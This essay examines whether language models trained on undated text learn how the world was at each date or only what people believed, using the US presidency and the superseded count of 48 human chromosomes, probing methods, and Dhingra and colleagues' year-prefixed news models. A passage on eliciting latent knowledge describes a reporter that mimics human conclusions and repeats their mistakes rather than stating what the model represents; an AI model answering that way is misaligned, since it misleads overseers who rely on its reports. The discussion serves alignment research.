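# Outdated claims in training text and how language models represent when text was written

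## Why training text goes out of date, and what a model might learn from it

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to each possible continuation. Developers train such models on very large collections of web pages, books and news, written in different years and sometimes in different centuries. Many sentences in these collections were true when they were written but no longer are, and others were always false, though nearly everyone believed them at the time. The model usually receives the text without dates. This raises the question of whether a model learns to infer when a text was written and, if so, whether it has learned how the world was at each date or only what people believed then.

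### Predicting the next token

Training works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*, the model starts with random weights. It processes a text from left to right and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. After many repetitions, the weights capture patterns that help predict the next token.

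Surprisal measures how bad a model's guess was. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, that token's surprisal is −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1000 has about 10. A token the model treated as certain has a surprisal of 0. The surprisal of a whole text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, and training lowers the average per token.

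The unit comes from data compression, because a text's total surprisal is very nearly the length to which a program can compress it using the model's predictions. Greene measured this on a megabyte of English news from 2026, about a year newer than the models he tested. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, and the standard compression program gzip reduced the news to 3.03. A small model with 0.6 billion weights reached 0.80, one with 4 billion reached 0.66 and one with 14 billion reached 0.60. These figures exclude the size of the model itself, which is far larger than the text. The models could not have memorized articles from the following year, so they must have relied on regularities that carry over from earlier text. Most words in a news story probably depend very little on the year, but knowing the date could help a model predict those that depend on it more, such as the names of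 office-holders.

Developers still treat this average as a central measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of using what a model has gained from learning to predict a very large body of text. He published the prediction losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated from his figures that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. As the loss falls, a model has to draw on subtler regularities in text. One of these is the period when a text was written, which affects its vocabulary, prices and names.

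### Sentences that are true only at a date

The sentence "The president is Obama", said of the United States, was true from 20 January 2009 to 20 January 2017 and has been false since. It is true or false only relative to a date.

The logician Arthur Prior built a formal system for such sentences in the 1950s. In his tense logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* (1999) explains, a function I(t, p) assigns true or false to each basic proposition p at each instant t. An operator P, read as "it was the case that", makes a new proposition that is true at t if the original was true at some earlier instant. So "Obama was president" has been true since 2009 and will stay true, while "The president is Obama" is no longer true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arthur Prior*, he argued that ancient and medieval logicians had already let a proposition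 be true at one time and false at another. Other philosophers prefer to put the date inside the proposition, so that the same words express something different each day, but on either view someone reading an old page needs to know when it was written.

A 2012 copy of the Obama sentence therefore contains no mistake. It is an outdated claim, because it was true when written and later became false as the world changed. "The president is Romney", written in 2013, is a mistake because it was already false when written.

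Many claims in training text go out of date. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) describe facts with an expiration date, such as which basketball team LeBron James plays for. Training text will include some sentences that put him at the Cavaliers and others that put him at the Lakers. Since training generally ignores the dates of documents, these sentences conflict, and the model may end up with low confidence in both answers. A model that could infer the year from the rest of the article would avoid the conflict, and we can calculate how many bits this would reduce its surprisal by.

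The date of a text can mean its time of writing, when the author produced it, or its time described, when the events it covers took place, and the two are easy to confuse. In a news article of 7 November 2012 reporting that Obama has won a second term, they are only a day apart, and for most purposes they are the same. In a history of the Great Depression published in 1998, the time described is the 1930s, some sixty years before the time of writing. Unlike a reporter in 1931, the historian knows how the Depression ended and that a world war followed. The historian will also write "the First World War" where the reporter would probably have written "the Great War". A model therefore needs to track both dates to predict the historian's next word.

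Dhingra and colleagues attach a single time to each of their examples, and define it as either the time of writing or a time when the text's assertion is valid. This does little harm with news articles, where the two are usually close, but for the history book the two times differ.

The two remaining dates do not depend on the individual text. The training cutoff is the date after which no text entered the model's training data. The present is the date on which somebody uses the model. Suppose a developer stopped collecting text in January 2026, and in December 2026 a user asks the model who holds some office. An article from December 2025 was recent at the cutoff but is a year old when the user asks. The weights contain no information about how much time has passed since the cutoff, so the model either gets the present date from the prompt or uses some default. *Do Language Models Consistently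 Encode the Current Year?* (2026) compares this default with the cutoff.

### What the world was like, and what people thought it was like

Outdated claims are only part of what goes wrong with old text. A biology textbook of 1940 might state that humans have 48 chromosomes. Humans had 46 in 1940, as they do now, and biologists corrected the count in 1956. This is a superseded belief: a statement that people widely believed when the author wrote it, that was already false, and that someone corrected later. The president changed, but the chromosomes did not. (Some cases fit neither description. "There are nine planets" stopped being the accepted answer in 2006 because astronomers changed the definition of a planet.)

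The two kinds of sentence follow much the same pattern in training text. Each is common in text from before some year and rare in text from after it, except where later authors are writing about the past. A model predicts both kinds better by inferring when the text was written. There are two different things it might have learned in doing so.

The language model might have acquired a time-indexed world model, which represents how things were at each date, regardless of what people believed then. This is in effect Prior's function I(t, p). The claim that Obama is president switches from false to true in 2009 and back to false in 2017. The claim that humans have 48 chromosomes is false throughout.

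Or it might have acquired a dated-belief model, an internal model of what people believed and wrote at each date, whether or not it was true. Instead of a truth value, this model has something like B(t, p), the share of writers at time t who would assert p. For the president, B closely follows I, because people quickly learn who has won an election. For the 48 chromosomes, B is high in 1940 and close to zero a few decades later, while I does not change. Researchers can therefore use superseded beliefs, unlike most outdated claims, to distinguish the two kinds of model. A single share for each date is a simplification, since people who live at the same time disagree.

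The training objective directly rewards B, the dated-belief model. A model is not penalized for predicting "48" as the number of human chromosomes in a 1940 textbook, but it would be penalized heavily for predicting "46". Training could also produce a model of the facts themselves, because facts are among the causes of what people write. Thousands of articles about an election follow from one result, and representing that result may well be more efficient than representing each report separately. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) makes the strong claim that a perfect predictor of text would simulate every process that produces text, including patterns in the physical world and the writer's mind. A language model could therefore contain both kinds of model. It might represent the number of chromosomes and, separately, when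 biologists got it right, and derive the 1940 textbook's sentence from the two.

How a network would store such a combination is an open question. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) offers some hypotheses for a similar case, in which one model has to speak for two personas, Alice and Bob, who know different things. Bob's knowledge might be present in the model's internal activity only when Bob is in the context, or it might always be present. Or the model might have a central persona, perhaps a truthful one, which it adjusts to suit the context. If we replace Bob with "a biologist in 1940", then under the first hypothesis a researcher who gives the model only modern text will find no trace of the older belief.

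The difference matters most for methods that search a model's internal activity for what it takes to be true. Such a method might instead find what people of some period believed. Nobody would notice this on a question such as who is president, which people generally answer correctly at the time. But where people today are mistaken, as they once were in believing that humans have 48 chromosomes, the method would present the mistake as true.

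### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers use probes to look for information in a model about when a text was written. As the model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A linear probe is a linear regression that predicts some quantity from these activations. To probe for dates, a researcher runs the model on many texts of known date, records the activations h at one layer, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is as close as possible to the year. The language model itself does not change. If the probe then predicts the year of texts it was not fitted on, the activations contain information about the date in a form that a linear function can extract.

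When researchers train a probe on labels such as years, they decide what it looks for. Researchers looking for truth often work without labels, because they want to learn things that people do not know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method answered yes-no questions 4% more accurately on average than asking the models directly. But a person's beliefs, including false ones, are also consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-no feature can satisfy the consistency condition equally well. They then added a randomly chosen opinion from a character named Alice to each of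 a set of film reviews. The method recovered Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was favourable.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probe may have detected only whether two words in the prompt matched, rather than an opinion. Still, they expect the problem to persist with other methods, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from features that represent the beliefs of different political groups and cultures. It seems plausible to me that it would also benefit from features that represent the beliefs of different periods.

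Past periods belong on that list for the same reason. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of more recent methods on data with features more prominent than truth (they count human beliefs among these) and found none that performed reliably.

Even if a probe finds the right quantity, the model may not use that quantity in its predictions. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the technique, that the researcher trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, so its success shows only that the activations correlate with the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions "leftover" information, which earlier processing has produced but later layers never use. This is a particular concern with dates, because any model has to represent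 the words in a text, and a word like "smartphone" shows that the text is recent. A probe could combine such clues to work out the year even if the model never does.

A causal intervention can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. For dates, one could run the model on a text from 1950, shift the activations along the probe's direction until the probe's output is 2010, and check whether the model now predicts a different president. If it does, the model was using something that lies along that direction. If the prediction stays the same, the probe may have found information the model doesn't use for that prediction.

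Both outcomes occur in practice. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects. In another, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from the activations, and found that a property which a probe could read well was not always one whose removal did much harm. The contrast can even show up within one study. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*

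A 2026 paper reports informative probes on the activations of two models, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. In Chameleon-7B, intervening along a single direction had a selective effect of 33 percentage points. In BAGEL, the same kind of intervention had no effect distinguishable from chance, and removing a larger set of directions did damage that was not specific to the probed property.

Interventions also have weaknesses, which *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) groups into two kinds. An intervention may be incomplete, so that the model can still recover the property from what remains. It may also be unselective, so that most of its effect comes from disturbing other properties correlated with the intended one. A year is correlated with many other properties, including spelling, subject matter and the kind of publication. The texts the researcher used to fit the probe also matter.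 If they were all news articles, the time of writing and the time described would almost always coincide, so a successful intervention would show that the model uses a date but not which of the two.

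## Two outdated sentences compared: who is president, and how many chromosomes humans have

Imagine a steady stream of news articles, the same number every day from 20 January 2009 to 20 January 2025, each containing the words "the current US president" and then a surname. Barack Obama held the office for the first eight of those sixteen years, Donald Trump for the next four and Joe Biden for the last four. A language model with no idea of an article's time of writing can do no better than give Obama a probability of 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each. "Obama" then has a surprisal of 1 bit, and "Trump" and "Biden" have 2 bits each. The average is

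½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits.

A model that has the exact date needs no further information to predict the president's name. If it has only the year, a little uncertainty remains for 2017 and 2021, when the outgoing president stayed in office until 20 January. Those weeks contain about 5% of the year's articles, so the name adds about 0.3 bits of information in each of those two years and about 0.04 bits on average over all sixteen.

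The model usually has to work out the date from clues. An article that mentions COVID-19, a name the World Health Organization introduced in February 2020, must come from Trump's last eleven months or Biden's four years. This reduces the uncertainty about the president from 1.5 bits to 0.7. But an overconfident guess can produce a large loss. If a model puts 99% on Obama and splits the remaining 1% evenly between the other two, and the article turns out to be from 2018, its loss on the president's name is 7.6 bits. Training therefore rewards date estimates that are as confident as the clues support, but no more.

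Presidents' names make up a tiny fraction of all text, but the same estimate also helps with the German chancellor, the price of petrol and the newest model of phone. (Dhingra and colleagues measured how much a real model gains on office-holders when it has the year.)

### Forty-eight chromosomes

Chromosomes are the structures in a cell that carry its DNA, and biologists had great trouble counting them in humans. Estimates at the end of the nineteenth century ranged from 16 to 38, with most in favour of 24 (Ferguson-Smith, 2015, *History and evolution of cytogenetics*). In 1912 de Winiwarter reported 47 in the testis and 48 in the ovary. In 1921 Painter found the Y chromosome, which de Winiwarter had missed. He settled on 48 for both sexes, although in 1923 he reported counting only 46 in his best cells. Over the next 33 years, at least 40 studies also reported 48.

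Tjio and Levan (1956) corrected the number in *The Chromosome Number of Man*. They used an improved way of spreading the chromosomes out under the microscope and found 46 in 261 of 265 dividing cells from the lungs of four embryos. They learned that another team had already counted 46 repeatedly in liver cells, but had suspended its study because it could not find all 48. Levan himself had recently seen a cell with 48 chromosomes and assumed it was normal. Tjio and Levan also thought that many published photographs fitted 46 better than 48. Written and photographic evidence for 46 had therefore been available for some time while nearly everyone went on writing 48.

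The arithmetic for the chromosome sentence is much like that for the president. Suppose textbooks were published at a steady rate from 1923 to 1989, and all of them gave 48 for the first 33 years and 46 for the next 33. The number carries 1 bit of information if the date is unknown and none if it is known. The model also needs the date here to predict the number, even though the number of chromosomes in human cells didn't change in 1956.

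In practice, the date of a text is a less reliable guide to the chromosome number it gives than to the president it names. Every newspaper switched from Obama to Trump on the same day, whereas textbook authors copy from older textbooks. If a quarter of the textbooks printed in 1958 still gave 48 (an invented figure), a model that knew the exact date would still have 0.8 bits of uncertainty about the number. To reduce that uncertainty, the model would have to distinguish a chromosome specialist from someone revising a school textbook. It also has to distinguish the time a sentence describes from the time it was written. For example, Ferguson-Smith, writing in 2015, correctly uses the number 48 in a sentence about the 1920s.

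### The argument that belief screens off the world

A textbook author in 1940 had no access to the true number except through what she had read or seen under a microscope. The chromosomes affected the evidence, the evidence affected what she believed, and she wrote what she believed. Someone who already knows that she believed in 48 will predict "48", and will not change that prediction on learning that the true number is 46. In the language of probability, her belief screens off the world from her text:

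P(text | belief, world) = P(text | belief).

If this holds in general, a model that perfectly represented what each author believed would save no bits by also representing the facts. Training rewards only saved bits, so it would not push the model beyond a dated-belief model. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment*, an essay on using language models for safety research, raises the same question of whether, in the limit of training, a model would learn the world from next-token prediction or whether the distribution of text differs from the world in some fundamental way. Its author thinks such a difference would probably not matter much in practice, but does not rule it out.

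*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) formalizes this assumption. A speaker in state w produces each sentence with a probability that depends on w and the preceding sentences. The paper calls w a world, but it represents the world as the speaker believes it to be, so it varies between speakers. One speaker might be the Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók and another a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker. The formula has no separate term for the actual world they share.

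*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes a small network trained on a toy encyclopedia of this sort. A third of the articles were by authors who believed one set of propositions (A), a third by authors who believed another set (B), and a third by authors of a further type (O). Of the articles the network generated, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author and the remaining 36% only an O author. The network had learned to write as one author at a time, and its articles showed no consistent view of the toy world. If A authors stand for biologists of 1940 and B authors for those of 1990, this is a dated-belief model. The paper concedes that the data were crude, since real authors do not write down random lists of facts. The toy authors also never found out that they were wrong, so nothing in the encyclopedia could have led the network to favour the facts.

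The screening argument is strictly valid only if "belief" covers everything in the author's mind that bears on the text. Painter believed that humans have 48 chromosomes, but also that his best cells showed 46. A model that represented only his conclusion would have assigned a low probability to his remark about the cells. The argument also doesn't cover text produced without anyone's beliefs, such as an automatic weather station's log, where information about the world clearly does help predict the text.

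### Whether facts are the cheaper thing to store

The usual reply is that a model doesn't start with a record of everyone's beliefs. It has to store or compute them, and representing facts may be the most efficient way to do that. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares this to continuing the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, where thinking of prime numbers is more efficient than memorizing the list. Similarly, the most efficient compression of human text may involve encoding the hidden variables that produced it. The paper counts writers' beliefs and intentions among these variables, and suggests that many passages about physical situations may also lead a model to represent the situations themselves.

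This argument is partly persuasive for the presidency, where one election result explains thousands of articles. But as long as people learn the result quickly, a dated-belief model can store the consensus about it just as compactly, as a rule that everyone writes "Obama" from 20 January 2009.

When people don't discover an error, the persistent belief can summarize what they write better than the truth does. Two simple predictors of the 40 studies that confirmed 48 chromosomes show the difference. The first assumes that researchers will confirm the accepted number and gives 48 a probability of 95%. Its total surprisal over the 40 results is about 3 bits. The second assumes that researchers will find the true number, so it gives 46 a probability of 95% and 48 the remaining 5%. Its total is about 173 bits. The true number helps explain why opinion moved to 46 in 1956 rather than to 44 or 50,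 but a model can store the new number in a few bits and use it to predict every later textbook.

There is some experimental evidence on which false statements training filters out. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained transformers (the networks behind current language models) on mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in the other a single false rule produced every error for a given type of problem. Krestnikov then calculated the correct solution's share of the total probability that the model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a 50% share.

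When the false solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct solution in 59.0% of pairs. When the false solutions followed a single consistent rule, models of up to that size preferred the correct one in 43.5% to 48.8% of pairs. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. For models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters, the figure was almost exactly 50%. When the consistent false solutions outnumbered the correct ones by 60 to 40, the model preferred the false one in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 this rose to 90%.

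In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that these results support compression, since random errors take more bits to store than a rule does, but he has withdrawn that argument. If models favoured whatever takes the fewest bits to store, the correct solution's share should rise when a false rule contains more arbitrary constants. It did not rise when the number of constants went up from 1 to 64 (it went from 55.6% to 51.3%). The share depended more on whether the model could learn to predict which error would come. The rule with one constant is an unexplained exception, because the model somewhat preferred the correct solution there even though the error was perfectly consistent.

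The history of the chromosome count includes both random and consistent errors. The nineteenth-century estimates, which ranged from 16 to 38, resemble random errors, and training might well favour a correct number over them. The figure of 48 resembles a consistent wrong rule, because everybody gave that answer for thirty years. Small models trained on school mathematics are weak evidence about biology textbooks, and Krestnikov's problems had no dates. But dates probably make a model less likely to favour the correct count, because a model that can infer when a text was written can predict 48 for 1940 and 46 for 1990 with full confidence, without having to choose between them.

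*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes a different way prediction could lead a model to represent truth. In the paper's data, true statements appear alongside other true statements and false ones alongside other false ones, so recognizing one falsehood helps predict the next. A one-layer transformer trained on this data first memorized individual facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false along a linear direction, which lowered its loss.

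In old books, by contrast, the sentence about 48 chromosomes appears among hundreds of true sentences about cells, and the errors that tend to accompany it are others of its time, such as most geologists' view in 1940 that the continents do not move. Recognizing the period helps a model predict the next error of that kind. The mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues found could therefore produce a direction for the science of the 1940s as easily as a direction for truth.

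A model could save space by storing one set of claims and, for each period, a short list of differences, since a biology textbook from 1940 agrees with a modern one on most points. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found what looks like this arrangement. They had Llama 3.3 70B play fifteen characters from the past, including Darwin. They then used a linear probe for truth to score claims that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. Training on 300 in-character answers led the model to identify itself as the character 98% of the time, but it moved the probe's score for these claims by only 0.05, on a scale from 0 for the average false statement to 1 for the average true one.

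The period did affect the activations. For all fifteen characters, the probe gave higher truth scores to false claims the character would have believed than to false claims on the same topics that he would have rejected. This fits a central picture with adjustments for the period, but it doesn't show whether that picture is of the world or of the consensus among recent authors. Sturgeon and colleagues fitted their probe on statements that people today classify as true or false, so either picture would produce the same scores. They also acknowledge that the probe may be tracking something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

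### Whether predicting an error takes more knowledge than making it

Another reply is that predicting a person's mistakes can require more knowledge than the person has. Suppose a model has to predict the chromosome counts in a microscopist's notebook from 1930, one cell at a time. Each count depends on the 46 chromosomes on the slide, how many of them overlap, and the microscopist's expectation of 48, which makes her inclined to look again when she gets 46. She can make her mistakes without knowing the true number, but a model that doesn't know it will predict her counts less well.

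People are poor at this kind of prediction. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) reports that even after an hour or two of practice, people did worse than the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 small, although they write far more coherently than it does. A predictor has to weigh all the plausible continuations instead of finding one reasonable one, as a writer does. Much of what the predictor needs has little to do with truth, and the paper mentions features of text that don't affect whether a reader finds it coherent.

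*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) goes further, arguing that a capable model has to represent more than the author, because authors interact with other people and with objects, and the model has to predict the results. It expects the model to represent the writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than things with a weaker causal connection to the writer. The chromosomes have a strong causal connection to the notebook but a weak one to the textbook, whose author probably never counted any. Almost all the text that gives the number is like the textbook, so although modelling the world can reduce surprisal here, the reduction is so small that a network of limited size might reasonably use its capacity for something else.

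The replies show that facts can help predict text and that a model may well represent some of them. The replies are weakest when texts uniformly repeat an error for a long time and few people write down the raw evidence. The mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes met all of these conditions, and we should expect some present-day errors to meet them too.

### Reporting what a model knows and reporting what a human would think

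In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a closely related problem. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. A predictor that correctly forecasts the false picture must have represented the tampering somewhere, and the owner wants to extract that information. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about what is happening, using answers from people who have watched the video.

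Two different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has represented into human terms, so it gives the answers that people should believe. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from the video. The two behave identically in training if the people who supply the training answers never make a mistake. If those people do make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes. If biologists in 1940 had prepared the answers, a human simulator would have answered 48 to the chromosome question and been marked correct, while a direct translator that had somehow extracted the number 46 would have been marked wrong.

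A dated-belief model is much like a human simulator that can be set to a given year, but it raises the more basic question of whether the language model represents the truth at all. The predictor in the vault learns from camera footage, which the diamond and the thief affect directly, and human judgement enters only with the reporter. Christiano and colleagues can therefore assume that the predictor represents the tampering and ask how to make the reporter honest about it. A language model learns from text that has already passed through human judgement. When it answers "48", a better reporter helps only if the model represents the true number and is reporting what a person of the period would think. The model may instead represent only what people thought.

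### Four tests

A model that contained only facts would predict old textbooks badly, so the realistic alternative to a dated-belief model is a time-indexed world model combined with a record of who knew what, and when. Both would complete a 1940 textbook's sentence about the number of human chromosomes with "48". To tell them apart, researchers need cases where the beliefs of the period differed from the facts and where the difference can be detected in the output or the activations.

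**Errors corrected later.** Asked today how many chromosomes people had in 1940, a world model gives 46 because that is the fact, and a dated-belief model gives 46 because authors now believe it about 1940. Their answers differ only if the correction came after the training cutoff. With a cutoff in 1955, a dated-belief model gives 48 for every year, since nothing in its training text points to a change. A world model might give 46 more weight than writers did at the time, because Painter's remark about his best cells was already in print. If it also gives 48, that shows little, because even a very good model of the world can be wrong when nearly all its evidence is wrong. A model with a recent cutoff that writes "46" in a 1940 textbook has failed to predict the text because it used hindsight.

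Some events became known long after they happened. British codebreakers were reading German Enigma messages from 1940, but the public learned of this only in 1974. In the notation of the previous section, I switches to true in 1940, while B for ordinary writers stays near zero until 1974. Both a world model and a dated-belief model predict that a 1950 newspaper will not mention the codebreaking. In a world model, however, a probe should find the codebreaking represented as a fact about 1941, and the model should use that fact. The Admiralty steered convoys away from U-boats it had located through decoded messages, so the fact would help predict the course changes in a 1941 ship's log, whose author did not know the reason for them. A dated-belief model would have to treat those changes as unexplained. Removing the fact through a causal intervention should worsen predictions of the log in a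 world model and make no difference in a dated-belief model.

The training text contains no reports of events after the cutoff, so a model has no authors to copy. A world model can still extrapolate, because people grow a year older each year and a president's term ends on a fixed day. A dated-belief model repeats what people wrote just before the cutoff, or what they expected to happen. It can also learn that writers change the president's name on schedule, so surprises are a better test than regular events. In October 1948, almost every American commentator expected Thomas Dewey to defeat President Truman, but Truman won. Given a cutoff in that month and a newspaper dated 1949, a dated-belief model predicts "President Dewey". A world model makes its own prediction from the evidence and should, over many such events, do better than the commentators. A single election would prove very little,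 but vintage models make it possible to run the test on many events.

If the date on an article changes from 2012 to 2019, the president changes from Obama to Trump, and the vice-president, the first lady and the governing party must change too. A world model should update all of these together, including the ones writers seldom mention, because they depend on the same election. A dated-belief model that had learned each association separately would update the president reliably and the others less reliably. But beliefs can also be connected. Someone who knows in 2019 that Trump is president generally also knows that Mike Pence is vice-president, and a well-organized dated-belief model would update both.

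Superseded beliefs make this test more informative. Between 1940 and 1970, textbooks changed the number of human chromosomes from 48 to 46, and the number of pairs from 24 to 23. They also began to attribute Down syndrome to an extra chromosome, which Marthe Gautier and colleagues discovered in 1958, as Ferguson-Smith relates. If a researcher shifts the date inside a dated-belief model from 1940 to 1970, all of these claims change together in both the activations and the output. In a world model, the output changes in the same way, but the activations still represent 23 pairs and the same cause of Down syndrome, and only the representation of what biologists knew changes with the date.

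## A model told the year of each news article

A developer who knows when a text was written can give the model the date. Dhingra and colleagues at Google tried this in 2021 by putting the year in front of each sentence from a collection of news articles. Their experiment measured how much adding the year helps a model, and the results can be compared with those of models that infer the date themselves.

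### Three faults of training without dates

Dhingra and colleagues describe three faults in models that learn from undated text. The first, which they call averaging, comes from conflicts like the one between LeBron James's two teams. The model often gives the answer that was most prominent over the whole training period. For 2011, their model trained without dates gave Theresa May as British prime minister, when David Cameron held the office, and Yahoo as Marissa Mayer's employer, when she was still at Google.

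Models forget more about periods with little text. The web holds more recent pages than old ones, partly because people overwrite old pages, so Dhingra and colleagues expected models to do worse on the more distant past. With some collections, models do worse on the recent past instead. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6 billion weights on shuffled web pages collected from 2020 to 2024. They asked it about facts that change, such as who coaches a basketball team. Its accuracy peaked for 2015 and 2020 and dropped almost to chance for 2024. They attribute this to older facts recurring across successive crawls of the web, while the newest have had little time to do so.

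The third fault is misplaced confidence about the future. People use a model for years after its training cutoff, and some of their questions are about a period its training text doesn't cover. Guessing is often reasonable. The capital of Alaska will almost certainly be the same in twenty years, while the governor is nearly impossible to predict. A well-calibrated model would be confident about the capital and unsure about the governor, and the answers it gave a probability of 90% would be right about 90% of the time.

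### How the year enters training

Dhingra and colleagues took a million news articles from each year from 2010 to 2020, and read each article's date from its web address or the code of the page. They split the articles into sentences and hid a name or a date in each. One sentence from 2017, for instance, warned that an election could hit the euro, and the missing word was "French". In ordinary training of this kind, a model learns P(y | x), the probability of the missing words y given the rest of the sentence x. Dhingra and colleagues trained theirs to estimate

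P(y | x, t),

where t is the year of publication. To do this they wrote a short prefix, such as "year: 2017", at the start of the sentence. The network itself stayed the same and had to learn what the prefix means from the sentences that follow it.

Every model started as a copy of T5, a Google model that fills gaps in text and has about 770 million weights. Dhingra and colleagues trained these copies further on the articles from 2010 to 2018 and kept those from 2019 and 2020 for testing. One copy, the dated model, received the prefix. Another, the undated model, received the same mix of articles without it, so a difference between the two should come from the prefix. The researchers also trained nine copies on one year's articles each. Each test question went to the copy for its year, or to the 2018 copy if the question concerned a later year.

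TempLAMA tests models on facts that change over time. It was built from Wikidata, a public database that records when many facts began and ended, and has 50,310 fill-in sentences on nine subjects, including sports teams, employers, political parties and heads of government. For example, "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for" should end with Real Madrid in 2012 and Juventus in 2019. The models were trained on a few of these sentences to learn the format, but these covered different people and organisations from the test, so the models had to get the tested facts from the news or from T5's original training.

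The scores are F1 scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with the correct one. For example, if the correct answer is "Real Madrid", the answer "Madrid" scores 67 out of 100 because it contains no wrong words but only half the right ones. The paper also reports each model's perplexity on the news, which is 2 to the power of its average surprisal in bits.

| | Undated model | Nine yearly models | Dated model |
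|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2010–18 (F1) | 30.6 | 33.4 | 32.1 |
| News, 2019–20 (F1) | 27.8 | 26.7 | 29.5 |
| TempLAMA, 2010–18 (F1) | 28.1 | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| TempLAMA, 2019–20 (F1) | 19.8 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| News, 2010–18 (bits per token) | 3.55 | 3.77 | 3.50 |
| News, 2019–20 (bits per token) | 3.84 | 4.54 | 3.76 |

### What the year was worth

For years covered by the training data, the year prefix raised scores by 1.5 points on both the news test and TempLAMA. For later years, it raised them by 1.7 points on news and 2.4 on TempLAMA. It also reduced the number of bits needed per token by about 0.04 on the earlier news and 0.08 on the later news.

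These savings are tiny next to the nearly 1.5 bits in the example of the US president. Most names in real news depend much less on the year, and when they do depend on it, the rest of the sentence may give the year away. For an ideal predictor, the prefix saves

H(y | x) − H(y | x, t),

where the first term is the uncertainty that remains after reading the sentence and the second is what remains after also learning the year. A small difference could therefore mean that the undated model had already worked out the year fairly well. It could also mean that models of this size make poor use of the year. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since the prefix made no real difference on TempLAMA to a model with 110 million weights (20.5 with it, 20.7 without), but added 2.1 points for one with 11 billion.

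Some of the improvement on news probably comes from copying the year in the prefix. About 2% of the sentences mention their own year of publication, and when that year is the missing word, the model only has to copy it. TempLAMA hides only names, so this copying doesn't affect its results.

The nine yearly models beat the dated model on news from their own years, which is full of short-lived facts. But their surprisal on that news was higher, so they were probably too confident when they were wrong. On later news they did much worse than either of the other two models. Dhingra and colleagues also tested each yearly model on the other years. Accuracy fell in both directions, but faster towards the future. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports the same asymmetry for web text, where performance drops more when a model trained on earlier pages is tested on later ones than when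 a model trained on later pages is tested on earlier ones.

None of the models predicted the TempLAMA facts that changed after 2018. The dated model did better on 2019 and 2020 because it more reliably carried forward facts that had stayed the same. In one apparent exception among the published examples, the dated model correctly placed Nigel Farage in the Brexit Party for 2019, the year he joined. It probably learned this from T5's original training text, which came from a crawl in April 2019.

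The prefix also reduced the training needed to update the model. When Dhingra and colleagues continued training on an equal mix of 2019 articles and older ones, the dated model needed 10,000 steps to match one retrained from scratch for 300,000. It lost very little of what it had learned about earlier years. The undated model also learned the new facts, but it lost more of the old ones because nothing in its input marked which text was new.

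### Whether confidence fell where it should

Dhingra and colleagues tested models' confidence about the future in two ways. They first took TempLAMA sentences that a model had completed correctly for 2018 and replaced the year with later ones, from 2019 to 2029. The probability of the 2018 answer should fall as the year advances, and fall faster for facts that had changed during the 2010s. It fell for every model, and the dated model showed the widest gap between facts that had changed and those that had not.

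For the second test they wrote 86 sentences whose answer is one of the 200 largest US cities or one of 249 countries. Some of the answers change nearly every year (the host of the NBA All-Star Game), some every few years (the city an athlete plays in) and some almost never (the location of the Space Needle). They measured a model's uncertainty by its entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives the i-th place. Entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one city and 7.6 bits if it spreads it evenly over all 200.

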